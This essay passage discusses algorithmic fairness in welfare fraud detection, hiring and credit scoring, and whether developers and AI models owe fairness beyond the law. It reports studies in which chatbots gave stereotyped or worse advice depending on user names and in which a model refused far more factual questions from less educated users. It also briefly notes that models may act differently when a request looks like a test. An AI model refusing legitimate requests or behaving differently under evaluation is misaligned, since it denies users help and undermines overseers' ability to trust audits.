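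A better model would not have answered every objection. The city had consulted a council of 15 people, including welfare recipients and their advocates, whose comments persuaded it to drop age and some other variables. The members still wanted the city to end the experiment. They objected to the policy itself, because they thought that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Elected city councillors learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

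### Reasons to keep judging the parts

The phrase "category error" is too strong. An entrance exam is only one part of how a university chooses its students, but if a question relies on experience of skiing, we can call the exam unfair without studying the rest of the university. We can criticise a scoring tool in the same way. Narayanan accepts that metrics can be useful as diagnostics, which may alert people to discrimination in the wider system. He objects to treating them as conditions that an algorithm need only satisfy to be fair. This claim is more modest than his title suggests, and more plausible.

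It is also hard to say where the whole ends. Narayanan wants to include the society around an organisation. But if nothing smaller than a society can be fair, we couldn't call one court fairer than another in the same unjust country. Comparing the courts means assessing parts of a larger system, and if we can assess a court, it would be arbitrary to refuse to assess the score its judges rely on.

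Another reason to judge the parts is that reforming institutions takes time, and Ruth needs an answer about her loan now. Narayanan acknowledges that criticism of biased algorithms has sometimes worked. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that favoured men, Facebook changed how it delivers some advertisements, and British police altered a risk tool after concerns about how it treated people from poorer areas. He thinks such cases are rare, but these changes happened without a general reform of hiring, advertising or policing.

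Some critics fear that small corrections might make larger reforms less likely, which Narayanan says is difficult to test. Companies give reason for concern when they advertise their bias audits but keep their tools' accuracy secret. But an audit can also reveal faults in the institution. Amsterdam learned about its caseworkers' biases because it measured their decisions to compare them with the model's.

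When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to those caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that this was also a decision in favour of a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare system and has postponed it several times. Anyone who thinks fairness is a property of the whole institution should find this at least as troubling as the failed pilot.

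Some critics of the project proposed alternatives. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, suggested an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have not applied. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says it might be better to prevent fraud than to detect it. Either might do more good than a fairer fraud detector. But until the city also corrects its caseworkers' decisions, women who apply for welfare will still be more likely than men to be wrongly investigated.

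## What developers and AI models owe beyond obeying the law

Amsterdam's officials had to choose which kind of error to equalise, how many applicants to flag and whether to use a model at all. Companies that build hiring and credit tools face similar choices, and the law usually permits several options. Cohen argued that justice also applies to choices the law leaves open, such as how much pay a surgeon demands. If so, it may also apply to a company choosing between two lawful designs.

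### How much the law leaves open

Under the American employment law doctrine of disparate impact, a hiring practice can be illegal even if nobody meant to discriminate. If a test excludes a much larger share of women than of men, the employer must show that the test relates to the job and that the business needs it. Even then, the employer can lose if it refused an alternative that would have met the same need and excluded fewer women.

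In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the employment statute, moved to close its pending complaints of this kind. The order did not repeal the statute, so applicants can still sue, but with less help from the government.

The best-known private case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as those employers' agent, which could make a software supplier liable as well as its customers. In May 2025 the judge allowed his claim of age discrimination to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling found that the software discriminated.

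The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on suppliers in advance. It classes most hiring and credit-scoring tools as high-risk and requires their suppliers to manage risks, examine their data for bias and make human oversight possible. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for these tools.

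Even vigorous enforcement of the law would leave developers a lot of freedom. American employment law bans discrimination based on race, sex, religion, age and disability, but not social class, which is the main concern of Rawls's fair equality of opportunity. The AI Act requires suppliers to look for bias but doesn't specify what a hiring tool should predict.

### Cohen's argument applied to a software company

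Suppose a company sells screening software to warehouses. Its first design predicts which applicants will stay for a year. People with long commutes or employment gaps score badly, and many of them come from poor districts. A second design would predict who could do the work after two weeks' training, but collecting the new data would cost the company £50,000. Of every 100 capable applicants from poor districts, the first design selects 40 and the second would select 65. Both are legal. The company chooses the first and tells its critics that an accurate tool can't avoid excluding these people.

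Cohen wrote about salaries rather than software, but one can adapt his argument to this case:

1. Fair equality of opportunity allows a hiring process to exclude capable people from poor backgrounds only if this is necessary to fill the jobs well.
2. The company says it accepts fair equality of opportunity.
3. Excluding the additional 25 people is necessary only because the company chose to predict length of service and did not want to spend £50,000.
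4. A company that accepts the principle can't justify an exclusion as necessary when its own choices make it so.
5. Justice therefore constrains which of the two lawful designs the company may choose.

American disparate-impact law already includes a test similar to the question behind the third step, since an employer can lose a case by refusing to adopt a less exclusionary alternative. The adapted argument extends that question to social class and to cases that no agency will bring.

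How a company weighs the benefits and costs of interviewing can have the same effect as its choice of what to predict. Let p be the chance that an applicant is qualified, b the benefit of interviewing someone who is qualified, and c the cost of interviewing someone who isn't. An interview is worthwhile if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently, if p is greater than c/(b + c). If b and c are equal, the threshold is 50%. If b is four times c, it is 20%. An applicant with a 40% chance gets an interview in the second case but not in the first. Her score may be low only because the company has few records of people like her. The company can truthfully tell her that she fell below the threshold, but it set that threshold by deciding how much overlooking a good applicant matters.

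*Algorithmic fairness and resentment* also argues that fairness depends on a decision-maker's attitudes to error, and so on how much they care about people from one group relative to another, rather than on the outcomes for each group. It draws on Gary Becker's economic work on discrimination and on P. F. Strawson's idea that people resent others for failing to show them goodwill. On this account, fairness is close to a personal virtue. An employer who accepts more mistaken rejections of women than of men because he minds them less is unfair to women, whatever his actual error rates.

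However, the warehouse company could pass the test of relative concern. It may care equally little about overlooking good applicants from any district, but its indifference does most harm in poor districts, where more people have gaps in their employment. That indifference is still wrong on the adapted version of Cohen's argument.

Hinsch's *Fairness and Non-Discrimination* provides part of the company's defence. Employers have a legitimate interest in reliable signs of how well applicants will perform, and they can use statistics for this purpose without prejudice, false belief or miscalculation. That is a good reason to let employers use predictive tools. It supports the first design much less, because both designs would give employers reliable information, but about different things.

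Competition gives the company a better defence. If a rival sells the first design for less, warehouses may buy it from the rival, and the applicants will gain nothing from the company's sacrifice. Lister's point about the surgeon who alone accepts a low salary applies here too. The company may have no duty to act alone, but it would have reason to support an industry standard or a law that also binds its rivals.

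The company could also reject the second step by accepting fair equality of opportunity as a principle for schools and employment law but denying that it applies to its products. This is the basic structure objection again, and some philosophers would add that companies should not try to promote justice based on their own views of what it requires.

### Lechterman on the privatisation of public tasks

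*AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor*, a conference abstract by the political philosopher Ted Lechterman, describes a view in which principles of justice and democracy apply to the background rules of society, and to a technology only indirectly, when major institutions use or regulate it. On this view, AI companies have no duty to promote justice or to ask the public what their systems should do, and if they try, they may be guilty of "an illegitimate privatization of public responsibilities". But Lechterman thinks existing accounts of how people, companies and the state should share the work of justice need at least a major upgrade to deal with AI. He also presents the opposing worry that there may be no other way to meet the claims of justice that AI raises.

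Lechterman argues for a similar view more fully in his book on philanthropy, *The Tyranny of Generosity*. In *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, which introduces the book, Lechterman (2022) says that citizens have a vital interest in controlling the goods on which their equal status depends, such as basic education, poverty relief and police protection. When donors pay for these, citizens depend on people they did not authorise and can't hold to account. He would not ban such gifts, because a ban could do more harm than good. But he thinks private help with basic justice should be temporary and aim to make effective public provision possible.

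Suppose the warehouse company goes beyond its second design and adds points for applicants from poor districts. It adds none for disabled people or former prisoners, because its founder grew up in a poor district and cares most about people who did too. If thousands of warehouses use the software, the founder has set a policy on who deserves extra help finding work, and nobody voted for it. Another company might give the points to veterans or churchgoers.

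But the comparison with donors is imperfect, because someone who doesn't donate to a school leaves the matter to the government, while a software company has to choose something for its tool to predict. The first design affects poor applicants just as much as the second. So the worry about privatisation is a good reason for the company not to add its own goals, such as the founder's extra points, but a weak reason to prefer the more exclusionary of two designs that both measure whether someone would be a useful employee.

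Corporate boycotts are a harder case. In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook and other platforms to protest against hateful content. Lechterman, Jenkins and Strawser list several dangers of such campaigns in *#StopHateForProfit and the Ethics of Boycotting by Corporations*. Companies can turn wealth into political influence, and their executives often take positions without consulting employees or shareholders. A large employer can pressure a whole region by threatening to leave. Boycotts may also make politics more polarised, and citizens can't easily tell whether a company's moral reasons are sincere or hide a commercial aim.

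Lechterman and colleagues conclude that companies need stronger reasons to boycott than individuals do. A corporate boycott should respond to something as serious as widespread human rights violations and be very likely to succeed. It should also be a last resort, do as little harm as possible to bystanders, and make public demands that show how it could end. If a boycott meets these conditions, a company may even have a duty to join it, and they think most people would say this of the companies that withdrew from South Africa under apartheid. They judge the Facebook boycott permissible at most, because there were democratic ways to hold Facebook accountable and the boycott's success was uncertain.

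These conditions are too strict for a company's decisions about its own products, because the second warehouse design, unlike a boycott, doesn't put pressure on anyone. But two of the dangers remain. Executives would still be deciding on other people's behalf, and customers could not easily tell a fairer design from a marketing campaign. Both are reasons for the company to publish what its tool predicts and why.

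Emma Saunders-Hastings notes in *Response to Theodore M. Lechterman's Review of Private Virtues, Public Vices* that applying Lechterman's account to existing, imperfect democracies is complicated. The American retreat on disparate impact is an example. Congress wrote that standard into the employment statute in 1991 and has not removed it, so a company that keeps testing its tools for disparate impact is doing what the legislature decided, even if it might seem to be defying an elected president. When public institutions disagree, a company can't decide what to do just by deferring to them.

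### Gabriel's duties of deployment

Gabriel takes a position between these two. Rawls thought everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions. Gabriel suggests that for groups that create new technologies, this duty plausibly becomes a set of "duties of deployment" to support just institutions and not to subvert them. These duties apply even if a system is outside the basic structure.

The suggestion takes up only a sentence in his essay, but we can apply it to the warehouse company. Suppose the government runs a good training scheme for people who have been out of work for years. If the first design rejects nearly all the scheme's graduates because of gaps in their employment, it subverts the scheme, and the company has a duty to change the design. The company would also subvert just institutions if it hid test results from a regulator or lobbied against a fair law. It could support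 them by, for example, giving regulators evidence about how its tools perform. But if no just institution is at stake, duties of deployment don't require the second design merely because it would admit more poor applicants.

Individual engineers have a duty to uphold just institutions too. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) recommends preparing students for this duty by teaching them about institutions as well as personal ethics.

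One objection is that such duties leave too little room for private experiment. Gabriel considers this objection to the related demand that companies justify powerful technologies to the public, and replies that people's freedom also depends on preventing others from unjustly imposing technologies on them. His reply works well for a tool that most warehouses use, but less well for a small company trying out an idea.

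Duties of deployment answer much of the worry about privatisation, because the company supports public institutions' decisions rather than making its own. They give the least guidance where those institutions are missing or unjust. Murphy would ask why a company should support a training scheme but have no duty to promote its purpose. If the government abolished the scheme, the people it trained would still need work, and the first design would still reject them. On Cohen's argument, the company still could not call their exclusion necessary.

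### Can a model itself be fair?

Companies that make general assistants also decide how those assistants should treat people. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character it wants Claude to have. It lists equal and fair treatment of individuals among the values Claude should weigh, and it relies more on judgment than on strict rules. Businesses that build products on Claude can't instruct it to discriminate illegally against their users. The document also notes that conscience and professional culture restrain people when the law would permit something terrible, and Anthropic wants Claude's values to act as a similar restraint.

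OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, has a more specific standard. Under this standard, they should treat similar cases similarly, ignore irrelevant facts about a user, and not discriminate by protected characteristics when making decisions, unless doing so is legal and suits the context. This is close to individual fairness, and it leaves open the same question of which cases are similar.

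The two documents overlap, but Anthropic's emphasis on judgment resembles the virtue-prior account of justice, while OpenAI's instruction resembles the norm-prior one. For Aristotle, a just person not only acts justly but wishes to, and nobody has established whether a model can wish in that sense. But people value fairness in a magistrate partly because they can rely on her to treat them alike, and researchers can test a model for that reliability.

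Another approach is to take a model's standards from public law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, by Hadfield, Hammond and colleagues, proposes, among other things, designing AI systems to comply with legal rules from legitimate institutions. This would reduce the danger that a company imposes its own values, but it would not settle how a model should behave where the law allows several answers, as it does in most conversations. For example, no statute determines how much detail an assistant should give to a user who writes poor English.

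### Tests with names and biographies

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT's answers depended on the user's name. They kept each request the same, changed the name, and used another language model to look for harmful stereotypes in the differences between the answers. They found such stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in around 1% for some kinds of task with older models. In one example, an older model asked for simple projects in "ECE" suggested early childhood education projects to a user with a woman's name and electrical and computer engineering projects to a user with a man's name.

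A low rate of stereotypes does not rule out other kinds of unequal treatment. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added short invented biographies to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated user whose first language wasn't English, compared with 3.6% without a biography. A refusal need not contain a stereotype, so the OpenAI test could miss this kind of difference.

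Models can also treat people differently when giving advice about them. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) asked models for advice in situations such as negotiating the price of a car, and varied the other person's name. Names common among black women received the least favourable results. The gap largely disappeared when the prompt included a relevant figure, such as an estimate of the car's value, but adding other details did not reliably help and sometimes widened it.

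All three studies used models that companies have since replaced, so their figures don't describe current systems. The studies still show that a model's fairness can vary with the task, as a person's can.

### When one disposition works like a rule

Suppose an assistant has a slight tendency to advise women to ask for £1,000 less than men in salary negotiations. A careers adviser with the same habit might see 300 people a year, and some of her colleagues would probably have the opposite habit. If a million women follow the assistant's advice, they will ask for £1 billion less in total. Or suppose the assistant gives 50 million answers a day to users whose names it knows, and a user's name brings a harmful stereotype into one answer in a thousand. That makes 50,000 harmful answers a day.

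In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic notes that all copies of a Claude model share the same weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up. The document suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and consider which way of responding would be best for all of them. A legislator thinks about a rule in much the same way. But Claude lacks a legislator's authority, since users can ignore its advice, and a different prompt may produce different behaviour.

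Rawls's point that individuals can't foresee how their separate choices add up applies less to the company that trains the assistant. The company can estimate the total effect of the assistant's advice from its own records, and it can change that advice everywhere in the next version. Training a widely used model is therefore more like making a rule than like making a personal choice under existing rules.

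The same reach makes Lechterman's worry more serious. Tech Policy Press' *How LLM Alignment Can Help Counteract Big Tech's Centralization of Power* points out that a few private companies have most of the control over these systems and could shape their answers for political ends. Governments also try to influence the systems, as President Trump did with an order to "free AI from ideological bias".

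The danger is greatest when a model advises on questions of justice that citizens disagree about. One prompt in *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a paper on the moral consistency of language models, concerns how a library should divide its money among branches. It recommends providing a basic level of service everywhere and spending the surplus mainly on busy branches and underserved neighbourhoods nearby. The passage treats maximising benefit and helping the least advantaged as one principle. Rawls would separate them, because the busiest branch may be in a rich area. A councillor who confused the two could lose an election. But if hundreds of councils took the same advice from one assistant, the confusion could influence public spending, and voters would have no chance to reject it.

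An assistant could reduce this danger by explaining the alternatives and leaving the choice to the council. This reason for restraint doesn't apply to how the assistant treats its own users. Hardly anyone thinks a user should get a worse answer to a factual question because she left school early, so a company that prevents this is not imposing a controversial theory of justice.

### Is publicity easier for models than for people?

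Williams objected to Cohen that a surgeon's colleagues could not check whether she was following an egalitarian ethos. They can't ask her to negotiate the same salary a thousand times with one fact about her life changed each time. Researchers can run this kind of test on a model by sending it the same request under a thousand names and comparing the answers. The model need not retain the earlier requests, whereas a human recruiter would probably notice receiving the same CV twice.

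Anthropic and OpenAI meet part of Williams's test by publishing their documents, so people can learn which rules are meant to apply. It is harder to know what the rules require, because "treat similar cases similarly" leaves open whether a user's age should affect the medical advice she gets. A published standard also shows only what the company wants, not whether the model complies. Compliance is easier to check for a model than for a surgeon, but companies can change a model after outsiders have tested it, and a model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. Outside researchers can test a model with invented requests, but usually only the company can examine real conversations on a large scale, as OpenAI did.

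The publicity objection is therefore much weaker against standards for models than against Cohen's ethos for people. A company could publish how often its model refuses factual questions from users with different levels of education, and let independent researchers repeat the test after each update. It would be much harder for the company to show that its executives chose the training goals out of concern for the people those goals affect.

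## Whether fair algorithms add up to fair opportunity

Even if every organisation tested its algorithms, published the results and corrected any unfairness it found, some people could still have almost no chance of a job or a loan, because opportunity depends on the combined effect of many separate decisions. The main factual disagreement between the views is whether fair decisions always add up to fair opportunity. If they do, it is enough to judge each algorithm on its own. Otherwise, someone also has to judge the combined effect, which no single bank or employer can see.

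### Two programs in a small town

Some researchers want engineers to apply the difference principle to individual algorithms by choosing the design that is best for the worst-off people it affects. In *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle*, Franke (2024) objects that such proposals rely on the unstated premise that a society satisfies the principle if each of its decisions does. He argues that this premise is false.

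A hypothetical town has two residents, Ana and Ben. Its council uses one program to allocate training and another to allocate money for home repairs, and can choose between two designs for each. The numbers show how much each resident would gain.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Training, unequal design | 1 | 5 |
| Training, equal design | 2 | 2 |
| Repairs, unequal design | 5 | 1 |
| Repairs, equal design | 2 | 2 |

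Maximin favours the equal design both times, because its lowest number is 2 rather than 1. Ana and Ben therefore end up with 4 each. The two unequal designs together would have given them 6 each, which is just as equal and better for both.

An inequality shows what went wrong. Let x(i, t) be what person i gets from system t. Then:

minᵢ Σₜ x(i, t) ≥ Σₜ minᵢ x(i, t)

The left side is the total for whoever ends up worst off. The right side adds up the lowest result in each system, and applying maximin to one system at a time maximizes only this sum. In the town, the sum is 4 for the equal designs and 2 for the unequal ones. But nobody would end up with 2 under the unequal designs, because Ana does badly in one program and Ben in the other.

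The two sides are equal when the same person does worst in every system. If Ana got only 1 from each unequal design, she would end up with 2, and the council would be right to choose the equal designs. In real societies low pay, bad housing and poor health often go together, so local maximin may be a better guide than the example suggests. But engineers can't tell whether it is by studying only their own algorithm, because that depends on how every other system affects the same people.

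The example also assumes that a gain in one area can make up for a loss in another. This is reasonable for money, but a repair grant does not compensate anyone for a wrongful jail sentence. With basic liberties, fairness in each institution more easily produces fairness overall. For example, if every court in a country gives defendants a fair hearing, every defendant there gets one.

*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) uses the difference principle to assess individual algorithms, but acknowledges that the principle concerns long-term effects on welfare and that engineers often lack the information to apply it. It recommends looking instead at the goods an algorithm distributes, such as loans or health. This is practical, but the council went wrong by taking this approach, looking at training and repairs separately.

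None of this counts against Rawls, who applied the difference principle to the basic structure as a whole. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a published reply to Franke, agrees that local use of the principle is not enough and suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income might do more. Such policies largely avoid the aggregation problem because they act on people's overall resources, but the council would still need a way to choose which programs to buy.

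### Could one comprehensive system avoid the problem?

A defender of maximin for algorithms might imagine a single government program that sets every household's taxes, benefits and health insurance premiums. Its designers would compare totals, so they would see that Ana and Ben could have 6 each. Nobody could opt out of it, and it would clearly belong to the basic structure.

This works only if the designers consider people's prospects over their whole lives. If the program instead maximizes the lowest income each month, it will make the same mistake as the council when the training figures are January's incomes and the repair figures are July's.

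The program also would not control everything that affects household incomes. Suppose it pays the poorest tenants £100 more a month and their landlords respond by raising rents by £80. The program's records will show a gain of £100, but the tenants will have only £20 more to spend after rent. Designers could try to predict how landlords, employers and schools will respond, but they would then be assessing institutions together, which is a legislature's work.

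The reply is therefore right about the unusual case in which one system controls a large share of people's total resources. The more of those resources a system controls, the less its results can differ from society's. A lender's scoring tool controls very little of those resources, and so does any existing hiring tool.

### When employers share a tool

Fair equality of opportunity also depends on how different employers' decisions combine. Suppose five employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants, and everyone applies to all five. If the errors are independent, the chance that a qualified applicant is rejected by all five is 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. If all five use the same tool and it gives each applicant the same answer every time, the chance is 20%.

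| Interviews a qualified applicant gets | Five independent tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 41.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 5.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| None | 0.03% | 20% |

In both cases, qualified applicants get four interviews on average and each employer has a true positive rate of 80%. Each employer's other metrics can be identical too. If the tools make errors equally often in groups A and B, equalized odds holds at every employer. The two cases differ in how strongly the employers' decisions are correlated, which no audit of a single employer can measure.

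Small differences between groups can also grow when employers don't share a tool. Suppose every employer independently interviews 50% of applicants from group A and 45% from group B. After ten applications, about 0.10% of people from A and 0.25% from B have had no interview, which makes people from B more than two and a half times as likely to get none.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision by one employer doesn't usually wrong anyone. If a shop rejects every CV in a certain typeface, the rejected applicants can try another shop. They think the moral problem arises when many employers use an algorithm with the same arbitrary rule, because it then excludes the same people from a wide range of opportunities without good reason. As a remedy, they favour making decisions less uniform, for example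 by adding some randomness.

Variety has a drawback if the shared tool is the best one available. Suppose it wrongly rejects only 5% of qualified applicants, while the five independent tools each reject 20%. With the shared tool, qualified applicants average 4.75 interviews instead of 4, but 5% of them get none, compared with 0.03%. Someone who cares most about the average would choose the shared tool, while someone who cares most about the worst-off applicants would choose the independent ones. An employer that wants the most accurate tool does not face this choice, because applicants are shut out everywhere only when the other employers buy the tool too. In this respect the problem resembles Rawls's worry about background justice.

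Employers can also lose by sharing an algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) call the widespread use of the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, they show that it can lead to worse hiring even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives. If two firms use one ranking, the firm that chooses second takes the next person on the list. If the ranking has overrated that person, nobody makes a separate assessment that might reveal the mistake.

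Two earlier studies tested how far such uniformity occurs. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that algorithms trained on the same data reliably produced more uniform outcomes, and that the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for foundation models, the large general models that companies adapt to particular tasks. How developers adapted a model made a significant difference, so two employers that build on the same model won't necessarily reject the same people.

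Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined systems already in use and found cases that every available system got wrong. Improving individual systems mostly did not reduce the number of these cases. Some of the cases were also hard for people, and dermatologists' errors partly predicted which skin images the systems would misclassify. Systems can therefore fail on the same case because it is difficult, as well as because they have something in common.

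### Four million job applications

Evidence from real hiring is rare because employers don't know where else their applicants have applied. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a vendor that screened applicants for 156 employers. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish how current employees play from how other people play, and uses it to decide whether to recommend each applicant.

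The data cover about 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers count these as rejections, since each position attracted about 2,400 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look further at applicants the model had not recommended.

Among people who applied for ten positions, the models rejected 4% for all ten. If the decisions had been independent, the average rejection rate would have led to only about 0.02% being rejected for all ten, though these people may have chosen positions that were harder to get. When Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rejection rate, they still found more people rejected for every position than independent decisions would produce.

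Part of the reason is that different companies shared 42 of the models, and an applicant's results from the games stayed on file for 330 days. But few people applied to two companies that used the same model, so most of the pattern must come from different models that give high scores to similar play.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every employer rejected was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani's team suggests that the excess in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised screening.

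The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists designed the invented applications to be about equally attractive apart from details such as names, so employers had little reason to agree about who was best. Real applicants differ in ability, and five careful recruiters working separately would often reject the same weak candidate. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability, so they couldn't tell how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done the job well. To find out, some employers would have to hire a random sample of the people the models rejected and see how they performed.

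The researchers also ran applicants through models for jobs they had not applied for. Each of the 939 people got recommendations from at least 52 of the 495 models. When the researchers considered only models for the kinds of jobs each person might plausibly seek, people needed 25 applications to bring their risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. So pymetrics did not exclude anyone in this sample from its whole market, but people had to apply for more jobs to be confident of a recommendation, which is hardest on those with little time or money.

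The same data show that a fair overall result can hide unfair results for particular positions. American guidance treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate as a sign of adverse impact, if the difference is also statistically significant. Over all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But about 11% of the positions that the researchers could test failed for black applicants, and these positions received 26% of black applicants' applications. Similarly, if one employer selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B while another of the same size does the reverse, the combined rates may be equal although both employers treat the groups unequally. An auditor therefore has to check the rates for each position and employer as well as the overall rates.

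### Language models that reject the same people

Employers increasingly use large language models to screen applicants. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from competing companies vary less than one might expect. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

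Kim and colleagues then had 20 models from five companies rate 60 CVs for 30 jobs, and simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a varied selection of models, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model, the figure would have been 75%, since every firm would have interviewed the same top quarter. Using varied models therefore leaves far fewer applicants without an interview than using one model, but far more than independent random choice. Some of the 20% may have deserved rejection, however, because all the firms were filling the same kind of job and some CVs were a poor fit.

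A second simulation, in which 30 firms had one vacancy each and 60 applicants chose among their offers, complicates the case against shared tools. Applicants who found a job liked it better, on average, when every firm used the same model. The applicant at the top of the shared ranking gets an offer from every firm and takes her favourite, the next applicant takes her favourite among the rest, and so on. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Someone who sent 30 applications was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who sent one, compared with about seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

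These are real benefits, but the average covers only the people who found jobs. With 30 vacancies and 60 applicants, at least 30 people will be left without a job, whichever tools the firms use. A shared model makes it more likely that the same people will be rejected next time. If the model has misjudged them, they have much worse prospects than equally able people, which fair equality of opportunity forbids.

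In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked where the agreement between models comes from. They compared ten openly available models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Each model repeatedly chose between two fictional job candidates. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models preferred the other candidate more than half the time.

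Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%. If each model had picked between candidates at random, independently of the others, the share would have been about 1%. Most of the new agreement was about qualifications, because the models had become better at matching candidates' skills and experience to the job. But post-training also made the models about 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose an older candidate. After it, they excluded 20.1% of candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35.

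The models in this test were fairly small and the profiles were brief, so the figures may not hold for the largest commercial models reading full CVs. The direction of the result still matters, because training that makes each tool better at its task can also make the tools more alike, and a bias against older applicants that most tools share leaves those applicants with fewer chances elsewhere. Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators measure how closely different firms' biases match, because no firm can do this alone. They also advise firms to use their own training data, though the results from Kim and colleagues suggest that separately developed tools would still agree a lot.

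### How a fair loan can lower later scores

Decisions can also combine over time, because a loan or a job today changes who qualifies tomorrow. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Liu, Dean and colleagues model a bank that lends to two groups. Borrowers' credit scores rise if they repay and fall if they default. In the authors' illustration, repayment adds 75 points and default takes away 150. If p is a borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change in her score is:

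75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A borrower can expect to gain from a loan only if their chance of repaying it is above two-thirds. Suppose the bank earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 4 from each default, so it wants to lend only when that chance is above 80%. Someone with a 70% chance of repaying would probably gain from a loan that the bank doesn't want to make, while someone with a 40% chance would probably be worse off.

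Suppose group B has 100 members. Twenty have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

| Loans to group B | Expected change in B's average score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +10.5 |
| 40 | +12 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 80 | −12 |

Group A has 900 members, of whom 720 have a 90% chance of repaying and 180 have a 40% chance. A bank that cares only about profit lends to 80% of A and 20% of B. The most profitable way for it to satisfy demographic parity is to lend to 80% of both groups. B's average score then falls by 12 points, whereas it would have risen by 10.5 under the original policy.

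Requiring equal true positive rates would do more damage here. The bank lends to 90% of the people in A who would repay. To lend to 90% of those in B, it would have to make 86 loans, and B's average would fall by almost 16 points.

Liu and colleagues prove that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each help a group, leave it unchanged or harm it, depending on how scores are distributed within the groups. If only 40% of A had a 90% chance of repaying and the rest had a 40% chance, demographic parity would lead the bank to lend to 40% of each group, and B's average score would rise by 12 points, slightly more than without the constraint.

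Liu and colleagues assume that the bank knows everyone's true chance of repaying, that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged and that people don't change their behaviour in response to the bank's policy. They also follow borrowers through only one round of lending. The first assumption matters most, and they show that fairness constraints help in more cases when scores contain errors. Suppose the 60 people at the bottom of group B really have a 75% chance of repaying, which the bank has underestimated. Lending to 80 people in B would then raise the group's average by 19.5 points. Credit scores also don't fully measure whether a loan improves someone's life, since it may pay for a course or a car even if the borrower later struggles to repay.

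### How temporary parity can have lasting effects

Hu and Chen reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018). In their model, workers decide whether to invest in training, and training costs less for members of a group whose earlier workers did well. A group that starts behind may therefore stay behind even if employers treat equally qualified people alike. Hu and Chen divide the market into temporary entry-level jobs, where firms must hire the same proportion of each group, and permanent jobs, where firms hire the best past performers. The entry-level rule raises the disadvantaged group's reputation and lowers its training costs until the rule is no longer needed.

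A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of a group's members train if at least 30% of the group's previous generation held good jobs, and 20% train otherwise. Employers give good jobs to everyone who has trained and to nobody else. If group A starts at 60% and group B at 20%, both stay there, though every hiring decision is fair by any ordinary metric. Now suppose the government requires firms to take 40% of each group into entry-level jobs, where people can learn. If 35% of group B succeed in these jobs and move on to good ones, 60% of B's next generation will train, and the government can drop the rule. If only 25% do, B falls back to 20% when the rule ends.

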